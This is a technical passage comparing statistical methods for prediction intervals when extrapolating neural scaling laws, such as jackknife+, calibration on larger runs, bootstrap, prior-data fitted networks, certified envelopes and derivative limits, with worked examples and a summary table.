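New methods can change the slope of a scaling law as well as its level. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with compute. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by 4 at 10²⁵. If the benefit grew steadily between those points, the design would raise the scaling law's exponent by about 11%. A developer who judged the design by one small run would see a gain of only 10% and might reject it.

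The developer can measure the new slope by using the new method at every scale of the pilot series. If the pilot series uses the old method, the jackknife+ interval will describe a target run that the developer no longer plans to train.

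## Which other intervals are designed for extrapolation?

Jackknife+ leaves out one run at a time, which mostly tests interpolation, and it uses the same formula for every refit. Other methods each address one of these weaknesses. To give a finite interval beyond the largest run, they all have to assume something about the curve or its errors there, so they differ mainly in what they assume. For example, the classical interval assumes a straight line, while weighting for covariate shift assumes nothing about the curve's shape and gives an infinite interval.

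Searches found no published study that applies the jackknife+ to extrapolating a neural scaling law. The most similar method is a conformal one from Bryant and Liu, which also builds an interval from the errors of refitted laws, but has each refit predict runs larger than any it was fitted to.

### Calibrating on successively larger runs

Bryant and Liu have direct evidence that random hold-outs understate extrapolation error. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to nine data sets, four of their own and five from published language-model studies, and measured its error in log loss in two ways. One test held out a random fifth of the runs at a time, and the other held out roughly the top tenth by compute. The error was higher for the largest runs than for the random hold-outs in eight of the nine data sets. In the Farseer data, it was 0.022 for the largest runs and 0.009 for the random hold-outs.

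Their method therefore takes all its errors from predictions of larger runs. It sorts the runs by compute, fits the law to the lowest 40%, predicts every run above that cut, and records each error as log predicted loss minus log measured loss. Then it moves the cut up by five percentage points and repeats these steps, ending with a cut at 85%. If the pooled list has m errors and the full fit forecasts a loss of L̂, the 90% interval runs from

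L̂·e^(−q₊) to L̂·e^(−q₋),

where q₊ is the error with rank ⌈0.95(m + 1)⌉ counted from the smallest, and q₋ is the error with the same rank counted from the largest. Each end has its own quantile, so a law that usually predicts too low a loss gets an interval that extends further up than down.

The furthest extrapolation tested with this method was to seven large Farseer runs, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest of the 400 results in the fit. Bryant and Liu's own formula and Farseer's formula both predicted the seven losses closely, with narrow intervals. The Chinchilla formula's predictions were too high, and its intervals were wider. Bryant and Liu plot these intervals but don't report a coverage rate. Seven runs would be too few to establish one, since intervals with a true coverage of 80% would contain all seven results about one time in five if the results were independent.

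The pooled errors are also far from independent. With 400 runs, the ten cuts produce about 1,500 errors, but these come from only 240 runs, and the 60 largest runs contribute ten errors each. The 90% interval leaves out the 74 most extreme errors at each end, and eight badly predicted runs among those 60 could supply all 74 at one end.

Bryant and Liu argue that the calibration runs must lie along the axis of extrapolation because conformal prediction assumes exchangeability. Choosing runs this way makes their errors more like the target's error, but not exchangeable with it. The calibration errors, which come from laws fitted to 40–85% of the runs, mix short and long extrapolations. This may matter little when the target is a few times larger than the pilot runs, but when it is a hundred times larger, most of the errors come from much easier predictions.

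A series of nine runs gives few errors to calibrate on. Rounding each cut down to a whole number of runs leaves five different cuts, after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 runs. These give 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20 errors, and a finite 90% interval needs at least 19. Rounding to the nearest run instead gives only 15 errors, so the interval is infinite.

Those 20 errors come from six runs, and runs 8 and 9 supply half of them. If each of the six runs supplied one error exchangeable with the target's, the range from the smallest to the largest would cover the target's error with a probability of only 5/7, or 71%. A developer would need about 32 runs in total to have 19 above the first cut.

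Half of the 20 errors come from predicting a run with at most 3.2 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Only one error comes from the longest extrapolation, which is by a factor of 32. The series can't test a hundredfold extrapolation, because the only run a hundred times smaller than run 9 is run 1, and one run doesn't determine a line.

For the nine runs worked through earlier, this method gives an interval from 4.9 thousandths of a base-10 log unit below the forecast to 7.7 thousandths above it. At 10²² FLOPs, that is about as wide as the jackknife+ interval. But the width is the same for every target, so the interval becomes too narrow at larger compute budgets.

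The method does better when the law bends. In the example with an unknown floor of 1.7, 16 of the 20 errors are negative, because lines fitted to the smaller runs underpredict the loss of the larger ones. The interval therefore extends mostly upward, from −1.8 to +15.0. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the true loss is 9.9 above the forecast, which is inside this interval but outside the jackknife+ interval, which ends at +8.3. At 10²², the true loss is 23.1 above the forecast, outside both intervals. Calibrating on larger runs shows the direction of the bend but not how much it will grow.

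### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap refits the law to random resamples of the runs and takes a range of the resulting forecasts, as Ivgi and colleagues did for their confidence bands. Each resample draws n runs with replacement from the n available, so some runs repeat and others are left out. Bryant and Liu use 200 resamples and the middle 95% to show the uncertainty of their error measurements.

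They advise against using the same range as a prediction interval. It leaves out the new run's noise, as any confidence band for a fitted curve does, and any systematic error from using the wrong formula.

The developer can easily fix the first omission by adding a randomly chosen residual to the forecast after each refit, to stand in for the target run's noise. This works if the formula is right and the target's noise is like that of the pilot runs. In-sample residuals are too small, so the developer also needs to scale them up, by √(9/7), or about 1.13, for a straight line fitted to nine runs.

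The effect is easy to calculate for a straight line if the bootstrap resamples residuals instead of whole runs. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the nine-run example, assuming that the law is exactly a straight line and, as in the earlier coverage table, that the true noise level equals its estimate from the residuals. The bootstrap figures approximate the spread of the resamples by a normal distribution.

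| Target (FLOPs) | Jackknife+ | Calibration on larger runs | Bootstrap of the line only | Bootstrap with noise added | Bootstrap with scaled residuals and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 89% | 97% | 35% | 85% | 90% |
| 10²² | 85% | 82% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| 10²⁵ | 75% | 57% | 83% | 85% | 90% |

Leaving out the target's noise matters most inside the pilot range, where the line is well determined. Far outside that range, the line's error dominates, and the bootstrap of the line alone does better than the jackknife+ because each resample changes the weight of many runs at once, while each jackknife+ refit drops only one. The 90% in the last column falls to about 86% when averaged over data sets, because nine runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

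Adding noise does not correct for a wrong formula. In the floor example, the bootstrap interval with scaled residuals and noise extends only about 0.0085 above the forecast at 10²², far short of the true loss.

Resampling whole runs is also unreliable when there are few of them. With nine runs, about one resample in ten omits both of the largest, and in those cases the refitted law extrapolates from run 7. Bryant and Liu's smallest data set has 35 runs. They held out the four largest, and their formula's error on those runs ranged from 0.005 to 0.091 across the middle 95% of resamples. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow if the optimiser stops too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2024 reanalysis of the Chinchilla data by Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that this had made the original intervals implausibly narrow.

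### Learning from invented curves

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible scaling curves, and gives more weight to the curves that fit the pilot runs. Its forecast for the target is a distribution that includes both the spread among the curves that remain plausible and the noise in a new run. If the true curve were drawn from the prior, exact 90% intervals would contain the target's result 90% of the time on average, even far beyond the data. The intervals' reliability therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior.

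In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do this calculation. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves from their prior and trained the network to give high probability to the later points of each curve based on the earlier ones. From the results of real runs, the network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of the target's loss or error rate, without fitting a formula.

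Their prior has three kinds of curve. The first falls smoothly, with or without levelling off. The second falls in two to four segments with different shapes. The third falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent that sometimes appears as models or data sets grow. The prior also includes random noise.

If the visible part of a training curve ends while falling, the rest of that curve never contains a new break. Lee and colleagues imposed this restriction because almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, and allowing for one would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. The network can therefore allow for a loss that flattens smoothly towards a floor, but it gives little weight to a sudden change of slope beyond the largest run. In one of their double-descent examples, the visible part of the curve only falls, and the network fails to predict the rise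 that follows.

They tested the network on 324 real curves and compared it with conventional Bayesian fits of standard formulas. Their main measure was the log-likelihood, the average log of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual result. On image-classification curves, the network scored 3.33 and the best conventional fit scored 3.02, so the network's density at the true result was typically about 36% higher. On 192 language-model curves, it nearly tied with an older network of the same type. On double-descent curves, it scored 2.57, while a Bayesian power law with a floor scored −10.84. The power law's forecasts were confident but badly wrong because no curve in its prior could rise.

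These scores don't measure how often a 90% interval contains the result. A separate calibration score comes closer, averaging the squared difference between an interval's stated probability and the share of results inside it. It ranged from 0.051 to 0.115 on the four groups of curves. Taking square roots gives typical differences of 23 to 34 percentage points. Some of that may be chance if Lee and colleagues calculated the score curve by curve, since later points on the same curve tend to fall inside or outside their intervals together. The network was better calibrated than the other methods on three of the four groups, but the score doesn't show whether its intervals were too narrow or too wide.

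The tests may also overstate the network's performance, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones. A broader prior doesn't always help. Adding breaks and rises to the prior improved the log-likelihood on double-descent curves from 1.20 to 2.57, but lowered it from 2.92 to 2.77 on simpler language-model curves.

The network needs no extra training runs. One experiment started from only four results and next added the run where the network's forecast was least certain. But with so few results, the prior largely determines the interval. A developer would have to judge whether curves for a new training recipe resemble the artificial ones.

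*Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) takes another Bayesian approach, using information from related models. It predicts the training curves of untrained model sizes with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. It then fits a scaling law to each of many simulated sets of those curves, which gives a distribution for the law's slope and intercept.

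### Every curve that fits nearly as well

Several very different curves can fit the pilot runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method therefore finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

An ordinary search could miss an extreme curve, so they use a method that can rule out whole regions of parameter values. It begins by rewriting the power law as

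L = E + B·r^s, where s = ln(C/C_min), B = A·C_min^(−a) and r = e^(−a).

C_min is the compute of the smallest run, B is the part of that run's loss above the floor, and this part is multiplied by r each time compute grows by a factor of e. In this form, raising E, B or r never lowers the predicted loss of any pilot run or larger target.

A box of parameter values has a lowest and a highest value for each of E, B and r. Its two extreme corners give the lowest and highest losses that any curve in the box can predict. If a pilot run's measured loss is outside that range, every curve in the box has an error of at least the distance from the measured loss to the range. Adding up these minimum errors gives a lower limit on the fitting loss for the whole box.

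To find the highest forecast, the algorithm repeatedly splits the box with the highest possible prediction at the target. It discards any box in which every curve's fitting loss must exceed the tolerance. It stops when every curve in the top remaining box fits within the tolerance plus a small margin, and that box's upper corner gives the upper end of the envelope. A similar search finds the lower end. The resulting range provably contains the forecast of every curve that fits within the tolerance and has parameters in the region searched.

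This guarantee concerns curves rather than training runs. Even the true curve could lie outside the envelope, because noise in the pilot runs can make that curve fit them worse than the tolerance allows. Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrate the envelopes on scaling data but don't present them as intervals with stated coverage.

For least squares and a straight line, we can work out what coverage a tolerance implies. Suppose we keep every line whose sum of squared residuals is at most a fraction δ above the minimum, RSS. Their forecasts at the target differ from the best line's by at most

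√(δ·RSS·h₀₀),

where σ²h₀₀ is the variance of the fitted line at the target, as before. In the nine-run example, RSS is 40 and h₀₀ is 2.51 at 10²². A tolerance of 1% therefore gives an envelope of only ±1.0 thousandths, while the 90% confidence band for the line is ±7.2. Matching that band requires δ = t²/(n − 2), which is 51% for nine runs and 2.8% for a hundred. A developer who uses the same tolerance for both would get envelopes with very different coverage, and would still have to add the target's noise.

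The envelope is more informative about the formula's flexibility. If the developer adds a squared term to the line, the 1% envelope at 10²² widens from ±1.0 to ±5.0, although the fit to the pilot runs barely improves. A wide envelope at a small tolerance is a sign that the runs don't determine the forecast, but the formula can still be wrong when the envelope is narrow.

The method needs no more training runs than an ordinary fit, but it can take a lot of computation. For a three-parameter law and a 1% tolerance, computing each end of the interval took under a minute. In the worst case, making the extra margin ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps with three parameters and 100,000 times as many with five. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore used a local search for the five-parameter Chinchilla law.

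### Limiting how the curve may change

The methods of Lee and colleagues and of Mlodozeniec and Frei both start from particular kinds of formula. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume only that a chosen derivative of the curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. With the first derivative, the curve beyond the largest run can't be steeper than the steepest part of the observed range or shallower than the shallowest part. If f is the curve and x_max the log compute of the largest run, then

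f(x_max) + m₁·(x₀ − x_max) ≤ f(x₀) ≤ f(x_max) + m₂·(x₀ − x_max),

where m₁ and m₂ are the lowest and highest slopes in the observed range. With the second derivative, the limits apply to how fast the slope changes.

A prediction interval must also allow for noise, so Pfister and Bühlmann apply these limits to quantiles. For a 90% interval, they use two curves. At each level of compute, 5% of results fall below the first curve and 95% fall below the second. The interval runs from the lower limit for the first curve to the upper limit for the second. If both curves satisfy the derivative assumption and are known exactly over the range of the data, the interval covers at least 90% of new results at every input, including the target, whereas the jackknife+ guarantee is only marginal. If the curves are estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

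If the law is exactly a straight line with equal noise, every slope is the same, the limits meet, and the interval is only as wide as the range of the noise. The interval includes the uncertainty in the estimated slope, which dominates in a short series, only if the developer adds it separately.

A scaling law with a floor violates the first-derivative assumption because the curve keeps flattening beyond the data, where it is shallower than anywhere in the observed range. In the floor example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10.7% at the smallest pilot run and 8.3% at the largest, but by only 6.2% at 10²² FLOPs. Even with perfect knowledge of the curve up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the method would put the loss at 10²² between 2.18 and 2.30, below the true value of 2.35.

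Using the second derivative removes nearly all of this error. The limits at 10²² are then 2.354 and 2.358, just above the true loss of 2.352. But this calculation also assumes that the curve is known perfectly. Nine noisy runs give only a rough estimate of the curvature, so an interval computed from them would be much wider.

Estimating derivatives takes many data points. Pfister and Bühlmann used between 100 and 1,600 in their simulations, and the estimated limits became more accurate as the number grew.

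Pfister and Bühlmann also tested coverage on two real data sets, with a target of 80%. One relates a tree's crown area to the dry mass of its leaves, and the other relates an abalone's shell measurements to its age. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by shell length, divided each data set into eight groups, and predicted each group from the other seven. They compared their method with four standard ones, two of which used conformal calibration.

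All four standard methods covered about 80% of results when the groups were random, but too few in some groups when they were sorted by size. Intervals with the derivative limits avoided this loss and covered somewhat more than the target. This is encouraging, and coverage wasn't measured for the other extrapolation methods in this section. But six of the eight size groups lie between others, so most of these tests involve predicting within the range of the data rather than beyond its largest value.

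A large distance between the limits can also serve as a warning. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the distance by the standard deviation of the noise and advise caution when the result exceeds 1. With the first-derivative limits in the floor example, the distance at 10²² is about nine times the scatter of the pilot runs. A developer who saw this ratio would know not to trust the straight line, even though the limits miss the true loss.

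### Comparing the five methods

When the pilot series is short and the developer trusts the formula, the bootstrap with scaled residuals and added noise is the easiest of these intervals to justify, though the classical interval is better if the law is a straight line. Calibration on larger runs is more useful when there are dozens of runs and the target is only a few times larger. The certified envelope works best as a check on the fit, alongside an interval that includes noise.

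| Method | Added assumption | Cost in runs | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on larger runs | The target's error resembles errors from shorter extrapolations | About 32 for a 90% interval with 19 separate calibration runs | Bryant and Liu plot intervals for seven Farseer runs but give no coverage rate |
| Bootstrap with added noise | The formula is right and the target's noise resembles that of the pilot runs | No extra runs, but unstable with very few | About 86% in the nine-run example if the law is a straight line |
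| Prior-data fitted network | The curve resembles those in the prior and has no new break after a falling stretch | No extra runs; one experiment started from four | Lee and colleagues report good likelihoods, with calibration errors of 0.051 to 0.115 |
| Certified envelope | The formula is right and the true curve fits within the tolerance | No extra runs | Mlodozeniec and Frei's guarantee covers fitted curves, not new runs |
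| Derivative limits | Derivatives beyond the data stay within the observed range | Probably 100 or more | Pfister and Bühlmann found somewhat more than the 80% target on tree and abalone data |
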